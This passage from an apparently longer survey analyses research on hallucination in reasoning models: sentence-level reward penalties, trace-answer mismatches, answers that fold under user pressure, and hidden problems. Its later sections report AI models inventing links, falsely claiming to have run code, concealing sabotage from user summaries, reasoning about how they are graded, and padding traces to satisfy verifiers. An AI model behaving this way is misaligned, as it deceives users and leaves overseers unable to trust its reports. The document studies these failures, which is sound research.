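The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token in a correct output that started at 50% probability is not pushed higher once it reaches 60%, and a token in an incorrect output that started at 10% is not pushed lower once it reaches 8%.

The standard version also averages over the tokens in each output, so a token in a 2,000-token output counts half as much as one in a 1,000-token output. Many versions add a penalty for drifting from the starting model. This penalty does little to reduce false remarks, since it lowered the memorisation scores Atmakuru and Goyal measured on QuALITY by only 0.52 points on average.

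### Reversing the advantage of a false sentence

Li and Ng trained models on 2,000 questions that each require several facts, mixed with about 8,000 maths problems graded only by their answers. The prompt for a factual question contains just the question, so the model has to answer from memory. HHEM-2.1, a classifier that detects statements a source doesn't support, then compares each sentence of the trace with relevant Wikipedia passages. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 if they do neither. The reward for the whole output is:

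reward = answer score (1 or 0) + average sentence score

The algorithm calculates advantages from this reward as usual, then adjusts them sentence by sentence. It reverses the advantage's sign for contradicted sentences in outputs with a positive advantage, and for supported sentences in outputs with a negative advantage. Everything else keeps the output's advantage.

Here is how that would work for four invented outputs to the lighthouse question:

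| Output | Answer | Sentence scores | Reward | Advantage | Sentences with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1.5 | +1.26 | None |
| 2 | Right | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 1.0 | +0.63 | The false one, to −0.63 |
| 3 | Wrong | 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.63 | The true one, to +0.63 |
| 4 | Wrong | −1, −1, 0, 0 | −0.5 | −1.26 | None |

Answer-only training would give outputs 1 and 2 an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so it would reinforce the false sentence in output 2.

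The method also affects how the answers are trained. Outputs 1 and 2 both end with the right year, but training reinforces the answer in output 1 twice as strongly because the trace before it has fewer false sentences. If the trained model fabricates less, some of the improvement may therefore come from training on the answers themselves.

The penalty can also miss an invented recollection, because it applies to claims that the evidence contradicts, and a claim with no basis is a fabrication even if nothing contradicts it. Suppose the model writes that it remembers reading about the harbour in a county history, and the passages don't mention such a book. The sentence scores 0, and if the output is right, the algorithm reinforces the sentence along with the rest.

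### Which comparisons share training data

The table below gives three of the six pairs from Li and Ng's twelve-model comparison, followed by the three models they trained with the penalty. Higher scores mean less hallucination. On TruthfulQA and the Chinese test HalluQA, the score is the share of written answers that a judge model considers truthful. On HaluEval-QA, the model must pick the correct answer from two candidates.

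| Comparison | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base → with sentence penalty | 38.2 → 58.4 | 48.0 → 83.0 | 39.5 → 52.0 |
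| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → with sentence penalty | 36.7 → 54.0 | 38.4 → 64.7 | 32.0 → 50.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct → with sentence penalty | 26.4 → 41.1 | 36.7 → 67.1 | 12.2 → 42.0 |

Random guessing on HaluEval-QA would score about 50%, roughly what R1 scored, but the two small models trained on R1's outputs scored 12% and 15%. Scores that far below chance mean that these models either systematically preferred the false candidate or often failed to give a usable choice. If unusable replies were common, part of the penalised models' improvement may come from learning to reply in the required form.

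Li and Ng's hand review of 200 R1 errors also used HaluEval-QA. The most common errors were wrong reasoning steps, followed by sound reasoning with a wrong final answer, which a penalty on the trace can't address. The remaining errors included "overthinking", where the model reached the right answer and then reasoned past it, and incomplete outputs.

In every comparison in the table, the models had different training data. The penalised models were trained on about 10,000 more questions than their starting versions, and the small R1 imitators had learned from 800,000 examples. The table therefore can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the additional training.

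In their ablation, Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on the same data mixture in three ways: with answer-only reward, with the combined reward but no sign reversal, and with the full method. The full method did best on HaluEval-QA and on maths throughout training. The second version is a useful control because it also gives the model sentence scores but doesn't target individual false sentences. The ablation doesn't cover TruthfulQA or HalluQA, so the only matched evidence on hallucination comes from HaluEval-QA, where the model chooses between two supplied answers.

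Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, later re-ran answer-only GRPO and Li and Ng's method on the same data with three other models:

| Model | HaluEval-QA, answer-only → penalty | TruthfulQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 51.1 → 54.3 | 19.6 → 18.7 | 9.7 → 10.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.8 → 73.4 | 54.5 → 49.1 | 17.8 → 18.7 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 69.8 → 68.9 | 40.3 → 41.1 | 23.8 → 25.2 |

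On average, the penalty raised scores by 2.0 points on HaluEval-QA and 1.2 on HotpotQA, and lowered them by 1.8 on TruthfulQA. These effects are far smaller than the 15-to-35-point differences between Li and Ng's penalised models and their starting versions on the two English tests. Hu and colleagues were testing a rival method, so they may have tuned Li and Ng's method less carefully than Li and Ng did.

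Their own method needs no documents. It scores a step by whether the model's other outputs for the same question agree with it, then adjusts the step's weight, usually by about 5%. Compared with answer-only training, it gained 0.6 to 2.6 points on each of the nine combinations of model and hallucination test. These gains are small but more consistent than those from reversing signs.

### Resampling from the last supported sentence

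In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied questions that come with a document containing the answer. Most errors on this task come from misreading the document rather than from gaps in memory. They use "faithfulness" to mean support from the document.

When the final answer is right, the method gives each sentence of the trace +1 if HHEM-2.1 classifies it as supported and −1 if not, with deductions for repetition. When the answer is wrong, the whole trace gets −1, including its true sentences. The scale has no neutral score, so even a sentence like "Wait, let me check" must be scored as supported or unsupported.

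The other signal comes from resampling. The verifier finds the first unsupported sentence in a trace, the researchers discard everything from there on, and the model writes a new continuation from the supported part. If the original output earns −1 and the new one earns +1, the part they share gets the average, 0, while each ending keeps its own score. The update therefore concentrates on the two endings.

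They trained three small models on 8,000 questions and tested them on five sets of questions with documents. Each cell gives the percentage of supported answers, then an accuracy score:

| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.20 / 44.87 | 81.32 / 60.21 | 90.12 / 69.25 |
| Answer-only reward | 77.29 / 38.71 | 80.00 / 63.73 | 81.80 / 69.90 |
| Li and Ng's method | 69.50 / 54.17 | 81.69 / 61.54 | 90.18 / 69.45 |
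| Penalties without resampling | 67.19 / 54.31 | not tested | not tested |
| Full method | 79.77 / 62.28 | 83.54 / 65.08 | 91.46 / 73.69 |

The full method scored best in every column, but the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model give little evidence that the penalties helped. With the penalties but without resampling, source support was only 1 point above the untrained model and 10 points below answer-only training. Li and Ng's method also scored below answer-only training on this model. If unsupported sentences in the trace were the main cause of the model's unsupported answers, penalising them should have raised source support more.

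The pattern is different for accuracy, which fell with answer-only training and rose with both penalty methods. But the accuracy score measures word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference is "1874", a reply of "1874" scores 1, while "It entered service in 1874" scores 0.33. A model can raise its score by answering more briefly, so source support is the better guide to fabrication here.

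For Qwen3-1.7B, by contrast, answer-only training cut source support by more than 8 points, and both penalty methods prevented this loss. The full method improved on the untrained model by only 1.3 points, so most of its 10-point lead over answer-only training comes from preventing that loss.

Resampling also produces evidence about single runs, because it compares two continuations of the same text. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the new continuation earned more reward than the old one 83% of the time. Nie and colleagues don't report how often the answer itself went from unsupported to supported, or how often that would have happened after a cut elsewhere. They did cut some traces at random sentences to compare sampling strategies, and the answers that followed those cuts could serve as a control. If cutting at an unsupported sentence corrected many more wrong answers than cutting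 at a random one, that would be good evidence that the unsupported sentences led to the wrong answers.

### Better answers from worse traces

Nie and colleagues also tracked the 1.5-billion-parameter model during training, using questions about news articles. The share of supported answers rose under answer-only reward, but the share of traces with no unsupported sentences fell. Both shares rose under the full method.

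In the answer-only curves, the rate of unsupported answers on this test fell from 32.6% to 25.7% even though the traces got worse. This is evidence against a simple carry-over account, in which false sentences in the trace are the main source of false answers. If that account were right, the answers should have got worse too. The full method lowered the rate to 19.2%, so about half of the total improvement occurred without cleaner traces.

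Measurements taken before training support the same conclusion. About 94% of the model's traces had at least one unsupported sentence, yet 67.4% of its answers were supported. Many of the unsupported sentences might have been irrelevant to the answer, so Nie and colleagues traced the sentences each answer most depended on. They deleted sentences one at a time to find the one whose removal made the answer least predictable to the model, then did the same for that sentence, and so on back to the document. This key path contained no unsupported sentence in 39.1% of cases, so at least 28% of all answers were supported despite an unsupported sentence on the key path. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figure is at least 39%.

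The curves don't rule out carry-over, because a trace fails the quality measure if it contains even one unsupported sentence. Longer traces therefore fail more often, and the traces could have become longer without becoming less accurate per sentence.

Alternatively, the model may have come to depend less on its traces. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only its final answers. They cut each trace at successive points and measured how far the model's confidence in its final answer differed from its confidence after the full trace. This dependence on the trace fell for 19 of the 40 tasks. Where it ended up low, training the model to answer without a trace brought similar gains. Such a model could write worse traces without its answers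 getting worse.

The full method's results also suggest that traces and answers are only loosely linked. On the news questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's rate of unsupported sentences fell by about 65%, but its rate of unsupported answers fell by only 41%. In Qwen3-1.7B, unsupported sentences fell by 35–42%, depending on whether the answer was right, and unsupported answers fell by about 15%. Traces that ended in wrong answers still contained roughly twice as many unsupported sentences as other traces, but hard-to-read passages would produce that pattern whether or not the sentences affect the answers.

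Training may also clean up traces that weren't causing errors. *FaithRL* (2026) describes a different method from Nie and colleagues' method of the same name. It raised the share of supported steps, while answer-only GRPO brought no meaningful improvement. Most of the rise came from traces that ended in right answers, where the supported share went from 52.3% to 68.3% on grade-school maths.

### Questions built from false sentences

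Nie and colleagues argue that a false sentence in a reasoning trace is harmful even when the answer after it is right, and they tested this with what they call an attack. They started with news questions that a model had answered correctly after writing an unsupported sentence. They gave GPT-5.2 the article, the question and the trace with that sentence marked, and had it write five new questions likely to provoke the same mistake. The original model tried each new question five times, and the researchers kept the one that produced the most errors. The attacks succeeded 59.5% of the time against R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and 48.8% of the time against Qwen3-1.7B.

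Keeping the hardest of five questions inflates these rates. If every new question had a 30% error rate and the model tried each one five times, the worst of the five would show a 54% error rate on average, by chance alone. The published rates may include this inflation, since the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on the finished attack set, 40.52%, is exactly 100% minus the success rate of 59.48%. Retesting the selected questions with fresh tries would remove the inflation due to chance, but the selection would still favour hard questions.

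The instructions also made the questions hard in ways unrelated to the false sentence. Each question had to include an extra distraction and require at least two steps to tell similar details apart, and the wrong answer had to look simpler than the right one. GPT-5.2 could probably write difficult questions like these about any sentence in the article.

The missing control is to apply the same procedure to a true sentence from the same trace, keeping the instructions and the selection of the hardest question the same. The false sentence matters only to the extent that its questions produce more errors than the true sentence's questions. Another useful control would be to ask the attack questions to a model that had read the article correctly.

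Even a clear difference would not show that errors in the trace cause errors in answers. The model writes a new trace for each new question, without the old false sentence in its context. If it repeats the mistake, the likely cause is a lasting tendency to misread that article, which could also have produced the false sentence. A successful attack would therefore be evidence that the false sentence and the wrong answer share a cause.

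Nie and colleagues then gave the attack questions to the trained models:

| Training | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, supported answers | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.52% | 52.25% |
| Li and Ng's method | 44.45% | 54.26% |
| Answer-only reward | 52.94% | 62.16% |
| Full method | 65.54% | 68.10% |

The researchers chose questions that the untrained models had answered wrongly, so almost any change to a model would probably raise its score. Comparing the trained models with each other avoids most of this problem. Answer-only training beat Li and Ng's method on both models, even though it made the smaller model's traces worse. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that unsupported sentences cause the weakness.

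Under attack, the full method's lead over answer-only training widened for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B but narrowed for Qwen3-1.7B. Nie and colleagues emphasise the widening, which was from 6.5 points on the ordinary news questions to 12.6 on the attack questions. For Qwen3-1.7B, the lead fell from 11.5 points to 5.9.

### Questions without documents

Closed-book tests, which supply no documents, are more relevant to invented facts such as the lighthouse date. Results on one such test, TruthfulQA, are mixed. Hu and colleagues found that Li and Ng's method did worse on average than answer-only training, but Nie and colleagues found a 4-point gain for it with R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and a 6-point gain for their own full method.

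Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, provide a more detailed test. They split a trace into separate facts, check each against an external store of knowledge, and add the supported share to the output's reward. This rewards true traces as a whole instead of penalising particular sentences. The answer reward is also unusual, because it pays 2 for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with different combinations and asked it 300 questions from SimpleQA and 300 from a Chinese counterpart:

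| What the reward covered | SimpleQA, wrong / declined | Chinese SimpleQA, wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 74.00% / 24.00% | 74.33% / 20.00% |
| Format and trace facts | 80.67% / 17.33% | 75.33% / 17.33% |
| Format and answer | 60.67% / 37.33% | 41.00% / 55.00% |
| Format, answer and trace facts | 57.67% / 40.67% | 58.33% / 35.00% |

Adding the reward for true facts increased wrong answers in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, on SimpleQA with the answer reward also present, wrong answers fell by 3 points, or nine questions. Wrong answers fell substantially only when the reward included the answer and gave the model credit for declining. When Ren and colleagues instead penalised declining in the full method, wrong answers on SimpleQA rose to 78.67%.

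On SimpleQA, the model got five or six of the 300 questions right under every combination in the table. The results differed almost entirely in how often it declined to answer. It was wrong on about 97% of the questions it attempted, whatever the reward covered. Ren and colleagues interpret the rise in refusals as the model learning the limits of its knowledge, but a model this weak on SimpleQA could improve its score just by declining more often.

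The individual differences are uncertain because these are single runs in which the model always picked its most likely word. Adding some randomness to sampling lowered the untrained model's rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA from 78.00% to 62.47%, nearly as large an effect as that of the full reward.

Missing knowledge plausibly explains most of these errors, but not every false sentence. Hu and colleagues took wrong answers by two 4-billion-parameter Qwen models, had a stronger model locate the error in each trace, and turned each error into a separate question. In nearly 70% of cases, the Qwen model answered that question correctly. They conclude that something in the surrounding reasoning had caused the error.

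If so, preventing such errors could also prevent wrong answers, as the carry-over account predicts. After consistency training, errors of this kind fell from 22.8% of all outputs to 16.9%, and the share of right answers rose by almost the same amount. But the paper doesn't give these figures for answer-only training, which also raises the share of right answers. The questions came from a maths collection, where a model can often work a fact out again, and the rewritten question may have been easier than the original step.

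### What else a sentence penalty changes

Scoring sentences gives the model more feedback. If all its outputs for a question are right, the model learns nothing from that question under answer-only training, because every advantage is 0. Sentence scores give the outputs different rewards, so the model keeps learning. Li and Ng emphasise this benefit in their theory. When a model has a probability p of answering correctly, the noise in a simple reward-based update, relative to the update's average size, is √((1 − p)/p). This ratio is 1 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1%. More frequent feedback would help with this noise even if false sentences had no influence on answers.

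Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) found in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* that step rewards can improve answers without improving reasoning. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school maths, rewarding either the final answer or intermediate calculations that matched a reference solution. Step rewards led to 63.73% accuracy and answer rewards to 53.75%. But in a closer check of 45 questions, only about 10 traces were valid after step rewards, compared with about 18 after answer rewards. The sample is small, and matching a calculation is different from stating a true fact. Still, the result shows why a penalty on false sentences needs to be compared with equally frequent feedback about something else, such as a placebo penalty on harmless sentences.

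Trace length is a serious confound in Nie and colleagues' results. During training, Qwen3-1.7B used an average of 231 tokens per output under the full method and 1,805 under answer-only reward. Reusing the supported part of a trace saves some tokens, but it happened too rarely to explain an eightfold difference. Shorter traces can change answers for the same reasons as any other limit on thinking.

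The answer-only model may also have been reaching its token limit. Training capped outputs at 2,048 tokens, and the model's outputs averaged 1,805, so more than half exceeded 1,500. Some were probably cut off before they reached an answer. If the tests used the same limit, truncation could account for part of the fall in Qwen3-1.7B's source support from 90.12% to 81.80%. Length is less likely to explain the results of Li and Ng's ablation, in which penalised and answer-only outputs were about equally long.

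The verifier also makes mistakes. Nie and colleagues compared HHEM-2.1 with human labels on 200 responses and found 86% precision and 83% recall. If those figures describe its detection of unsupported sentences, about one in seven of the sentences it flagged were fine. That proportion grows as training makes unsupported sentences rarer. Suppose 30% of sentences in the labelled sample were unsupported. If only 5% were unsupported late in training, the same verifier would be wrong about more than half of the sentences it flagged, and the penalty would fall mostly on true statements.

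Whether the method works can depend on the verifier. When Qwen3-8B replaced HHEM-2.1, source support fell during training for both Qwen3-1.7B, which ended at 83.36%, and Qwen3-0.6B, which went from 81.32% to 76.05%.

A sentence can also be true when the supplied document doesn't support it, and the document itself can be wrong. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) addresses this with a reward model that first judges whether the source supports a sentence, then reasons about whether the sentence is correct. *GRACE* (2026) addresses a related risk, that a model learns to satisfy its verifier, by grading the finished traces with a different model from the one that supplied the reward.

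A model can satisfy a verifier by writing true sentences that don't help answer the question. One of Nie and colleagues' models had to determine which of two films had the older director. Its trace repeatedly restated who directed each film and included both directors' birth dates, but never compared the dates. Almost every sentence was safe from the penalty for false sentences because it came from the document. Nie and colleagues added a penalty for near-duplicate sentences to discourage this.

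It is also unclear which false sentences a penalty should cover. A model that proposes 1862, checks it and rejects it has written a false sentence before reaching a sound answer. Atmakuru and Goyal warn that penalising every such sentence might suppress the exploration that makes reasoning useful. Exempting retracted claims wouldn't be safe either, since the models in their study memorised them just as strongly.

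Finally, a penalty may hide false claims instead of making them rarer. A model trained this way could stop writing that the harbour opened in 1859 but still rely on that date, or it could keep the trace vague and invent the year in its answer. Ren and colleagues' results fit this possibility. During training, the facts in the model's traces became steadily more accurate, yet almost all its attempted SimpleQA answers were still wrong. Researchers could look for hidden claims by asking the trained model directly when the harbour opened. They could also swap traces between the penalised model and one trained only on answers, as in the F(1, 0) and F(0, 1) comparisons, to see how much of any improvement depends on cleaner traces.

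## Answers that depart from the trace, and claims of actions never taken

A penalty on false sentences in the trace can't prevent a fabrication that first appears in the final answer. Models sometimes contradict their own traces, though this accounts for only a small share of wrong answers to ordinary factual questions. When a user keeps objecting to a right answer and the model switches to a wrong one, the trace is still right about half the time. Claims about actions, such as running code or searching the web, provide a different kind of evidence because they can be checked against a log.

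### Mismatches on factual questions

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, define a think-answer mismatch as an answer that doesn't agree in meaning with the trace before it. They collected wrong answers from three models on SimpleQA and TriviaQA and had Qwen3-32B judge which ones contained a mismatch:

| Model | Training in reasoning | Mismatches among wrong answers, SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
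|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen | Imitation only | 1.0% | 1.7% |

At least 95% of the wrong answers therefore had no detected mismatch. As with Li and Ng's hand-sorted errors, agreement between trace and answer doesn't show what caused the error. The lowest rates may not be meaningful, because a judge that wrongly flagged one output in 100 would produce a rate of 1% even if there were no real mismatches.

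Some of the wrong outputs weren't fabrications. In 15–18% of DeepMath-Zero's wrong outputs, the judge found that the model had kept repeating the same flawed reasoning. In the example Yao and colleagues give, the model never reached an answer.

Across a wider set of released models, those trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning answered more factual questions correctly than their non-reasoning counterparts. Most of those trained by only one of these methods did worse than their counterparts. Yao and colleagues didn't train any of the models, so differences in data and other settings could also explain the pattern.

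Yao and colleagues illustrate a mismatch with a question about which musician founded the Red Hot Peppers. The distilled model's trace gave Freddie Keppard, with a caveat that it wasn't entirely confident, but its final answer was Fred Hager, without hedging. Yao and colleagues list Keppard as the correct answer, but the Red Hot Peppers were Jelly Roll Morton's band, so both names are wrong. Missing knowledge would produce the same pattern in the lighthouse example, where the trace might give 1862 and the answer 1859.

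The answer also described the band as a studio group associated with OKeh Records. A mismatch check that focuses on the founder's name would miss an invented detail like this if the name matched the trace. Fabrications that begin in the answer could therefore be more common in long replies than the table suggests.

### Right traces and wrong answers under pressure

Mismatches are much more common when a user disputes a right answer. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, asked models a question and then challenged the answer eight times without offering new evidence. Some challenges expressed doubt, some appealed to experts and some suggested a particular wrong answer. For each question the model initially answered correctly, the researchers found the first round in which its answer became wrong. A judge model then read the trace from that round, without seeing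 the question or the correct answer, and identified which option the reasoning led to.

In one case, the question was where tonsillar tissue is commonly found. After the user asked "Are you sure?", Qwen3-32B worked through the options again and correctly concluded in its trace that the answer was C, but then answered D.

With thinking on, about half of Qwen3-32B's first wrong answers followed a trace that had reached the right conclusion. With thinking off, the share was 13–15%. Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that reasoning causes the gap between trace and answer. But thinking also made the model much less likely to give in. Multiplying their two rates gives the last two columns here, as shares of the questions that the model first answered correctly:

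| Question set | Thinking | Answer became wrong | Wrong answer, right reasoning | Wrong answer, wrong or unclear reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency (general knowledge) | Off | 30.1% | 3.9% | 26.2% |
| MT-Consistency | On | 12.0% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | Off | 37.1% | 5.4% | 31.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | On | 17.5% | 8.8% | 8.8% |

Thinking raised the rate of correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer by only 2 to 3 points. Most of the change in the headline share came from a large drop in the other kind of error. The comparison is also uneven. With thinking off, there is no separate trace, so the judge can only read the reasoning in the visible reply, which is more likely to agree with the answer given there.

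The judge's labels seem fairly reliable. GPT-4o reviewed 100 of the mismatches and identified the same option in 86, a different option in one, and no clear conclusion in 13. The other models provide less evidence. GPT-OSS-20B's rates of 53% and 86% come from only 17 and 14 wrong answers.

Random sampling could explain some of the mismatches. In the runs that ended in a mismatch, the researchers found that Qwen3-32B gave the right letter an average probability of 82% just after its trace. They infer that something overrides the trace's conclusion as the model writes its answer. But a model that gives the right letter a 95% probability in every round still has a 34% chance of choosing a wrong one at least once in eight rounds. Regenerating only the answer several times from the same trace would show whether the error came from random sampling.

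Li, Krishnan and Padman also tried to repair the mismatches by having the model rewrite its answer to agree with the trace's conclusion. On MT-Consistency, this corrected 13% of the answers it was applied to and changed 56% from right to wrong. So when the trace and answer disagreed, the answer was often the better of the two. The researchers attribute the failure to the traces, which by then mentioned both the right option and the one the user had suggested.

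A trace can reach the right conclusion and still be the source of a false answer. If the trace considers a false claim and rejects it before reaching that conclusion, the model could still have used the claim in its answer. If every statement in the trace is true, the answer can't have copied a false claim from it. The false claim could also have come from the user's message.

### Problems that a model notes in its trace and hides in its answer

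Sometimes a model writes in its trace that it lacks something it needs, then answers as if it had it. The Verge's *OpenAI’s new model is better at reasoning and, occasionally, deceiving* describes an early example from the 2024 release of o1-preview. OpenAI researchers asked the model for a brownie recipe with online references. It acknowledged in its trace that it couldn't open web addresses, but it didn't tell the user and supplied made-up links.

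In the lighthouse example, this would be a trace containing "I have no source for this date", followed by a confident answer of 1862. The trace contains no false claim about the date, so the answer can't have carried one over from it in that run. Penalising false sentences in the trace wouldn't help, because the sentence about having no source is true.

The trace might still have contributed to the false answer. For example, a model can correctly write that it doesn't know a year, then plan to give a plausible one because the user expects it. Deleting that plan might change the answer, even though the plan isn't a false statement.

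Halstead and Westover describe a case in which the model seems to have had such a plan. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini to factor 6,340,427 by a prescribed procedure. According to the summary of its trace, the model settled on an answer using quick checks, recognised that it had skipped steps, and decided to tell the user that it hadn't. It also wrongly concluded that the number was prime, when it is 1,861 × 3,407. Halstead and Westover chose this example because it is blatant, but they report that the model often claimed to have skipped nothing when given the same prompt. A summary is weaker evidence than a full trace because, as Yu and colleagues point out, it can't establish what happened in the steps it omits.

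Forkast, a news site, reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for cheating and sabotage in 2026. The model often described a strategy as cheating in its trace, then played it down or left it out of its summary for the user. In 76% of the runs in which it actively continued sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage without disclosing it. This figure covers only the sabotage tests, and it measures omissions, which are fabrications only if the summary also makes a false claim.

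OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more "verbalized metagaming" than for the previous model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses this term for reasoning in the trace about how the model will be graded or rewarded. A model can do this without hiding anything from a user, so it is different behaviour from the pattern that Forkast says the increase confirms.

An honest remark early in a trace also doesn't mean the rest is honest. *Trilemma* (2026) studied AI agents that had to balance honesty against confidentiality and completing a task. In one run, an agent representing an employee noted that calling her strong for a certain task would contradict her own assessment. By the end of its trace, it had decided the claim was defensible. About half of the runs in which agents misled someone ended in motivated reasoning of this kind. The false claim appears in the trace before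 it reaches the answer, so these cases are consistent with carry-over, although the agent's goal could have produced the claim in both places. A grader who stopped at the first honest remark would misclassify these cases.

*What Do We Tell the Humans?*, AI Digest's analysis of false claims by AI agents, reports that agents rarely state an intention to lie openly and more often tell self-serving falsehoods without stating any such intention. Yu and colleagues caution that even a persistent or self-contradictory falsehood doesn't establish intent. To show that a model was misleading someone strategically, an experimenter would have to vary the model's incentives or the information available to it.

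### Claims of having run code

The best-known study of false claims about actions is *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), in which Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce tested an early version of OpenAI's o3. The model had no tool for running code. The researchers talked to it, used another AI model to hold many more conversations with it, and searched the transcripts for such claims.

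The model often claimed to have run code. In one conversation, a user asked for a large random prime number. The model gave a number that wasn't prime and claimed to have tested it with a program. When the user pointed out the error, the model blamed a copying mistake. In another conversation, it claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT. The researchers found similar claims from other OpenAI reasoning models and, less often, from the company's ordinary models.

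Because OpenAI hid o3's traces, these findings cover only its answers. The study can't show whether the model began pretending to run the code in its trace or only when it wrote to the user. The researchers offer three hypotheses. Training may have rewarded right answers without checking the model's claims about how it got them. The model may have learned to solve problems with a code tool and kept behaving as though it had one. It may also be unable to describe its earlier work accurately once the system has discarded the trace.

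Later models have also shown misleading behaviour involving tools. OpenAI found a behaviour it calls "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations" in GPT-5.1 Thinking and includes it in its deception tests for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Suppose a model with no search tool writes "I searched the county archive and found 1862" in its visible trace, then answers "According to the county archive, the lighthouse opened in 1862." This case fits carry-over better than one in which the trace only plans a search, a pattern Gekhman and colleagues found to be common when search was unavailable. But it doesn't prove carry-over, because a model that has learned to attribute facts to sources could invent the archive separately in the trace and in the answer.

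The sentence also makes false claims about both the search and the date. Deleting only the search from the trace might remove the archive from the answer but leave 1862 in place. In that case, the false attribution would have come from the trace, but not the false date. An experimenter who counted only wrong dates would find no effect, even though the answer would no longer cite an archive.

### Whether discarded traces are to blame

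The hypothesis about discarded traces can explain only some of these claims. When a model writes its first answer, the trace for that answer is still in its context, so a missing trace can't be why it claims to have run code. The hypothesis applies to later turns, when the user asks how the model got its result and the model has to reconstruct work it can no longer read.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, studied a simpler version of this problem. In Hangman, the host picks a secret word and the other player guesses its letters. If the model, as host, picks the word in its trace and the system then discards the trace, the conversation has no record of it. The researchers paused the game and made several copies of the conversation. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word, and in each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate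 that fitted the letters so far. A consistent model would confirm the word it revealed and reject the rest.

Models that saw only the public conversation failed this test regardless of size. The researchers also found this failure in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Giving a model a private memory restored its consistency. The researchers treat keeping the whole trace as the best case, though it is resource-intensive.

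They support this with a proof. Suppose the conversation so far fits both "cat" and "car", and the player guesses T. The right reply depends on which word the model picked. But a model that reads only the conversation gives each possible reply the same probability whichever word it picked, so it can't be reliably right in both cases.

The proof holds only if the model could have picked either word, because a model that always picks "cat" in that conversation can answer consistently with no memory. Similarly, a model without its old trace can still describe its earlier reasoning accurately if it would reason the same way again, but it has to guess if its reasoning varies from run to run. False accounts of earlier work should therefore be most common where the reasoning was most variable, but nobody has tested this yet.

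In *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how deleting old traces affects longer tasks. They gave eight open models tasks that took two to eight turns and required tools. In one condition, the models kept all their traces. In another, the researchers deleted the traces from earlier turns but kept the tool calls and their results.

| Model | Tasks completed, traces kept | Tasks completed, earlier traces deleted |
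|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% |
| GLM-Z1-9B-0414 | 19.2% | 2.7% |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% |

Deleting the traces almost completely disabled two models and had little effect on most of the others. Model size didn't predict the result. Some models appear to redo the lost work. In one task, Qwen3-8B needed six tool calls with its traces and 410 without them, and completed the task both times.

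These experiments measured task success and repeated tool calls, not honesty. A model could complete a task and then misreport how it did so, or fail and report the failure accurately. Because the tool calls stayed in the conversation, a model whose traces had been deleted could still see whether it had run any code. Discarded traces are therefore a better explanation for false accounts of reasoning than for false claims of tool use.

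Whether old traces disappear also depends on the service. According to Li, Jia and colleagues, OpenAI carries them forward among its own models by default, Anthropic's servers strip traces from earlier turns, and DeepSeek's interface ignores them. Anyone testing the hypothesis needs to record which policy was in force.

Keeping an old trace can also make a model more likely to stick with a wrong answer. *AhaPro* (2026) tested this with rebus puzzles, in which pictures stand for words. After a model answered wrongly, the researchers gave it evidence of a conflict, with or without its earlier reasoning. Removing the reasoning reduced the rate at which models kept their wrong answers by 31.7 percentage points for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 38.6 for Qwen 3.8 Max. But the share of answers that became right rose only slightly.

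Earlier reasoning therefore helped keep a particular wrong answer in place, but without it, the models mostly switched to a different wrong answer. Counting changed answers would again overstate how much the trace affects reliability. Removing the reasoning also produced more errors in cases where the model had been right.

### Invented tool calls after reasoning training

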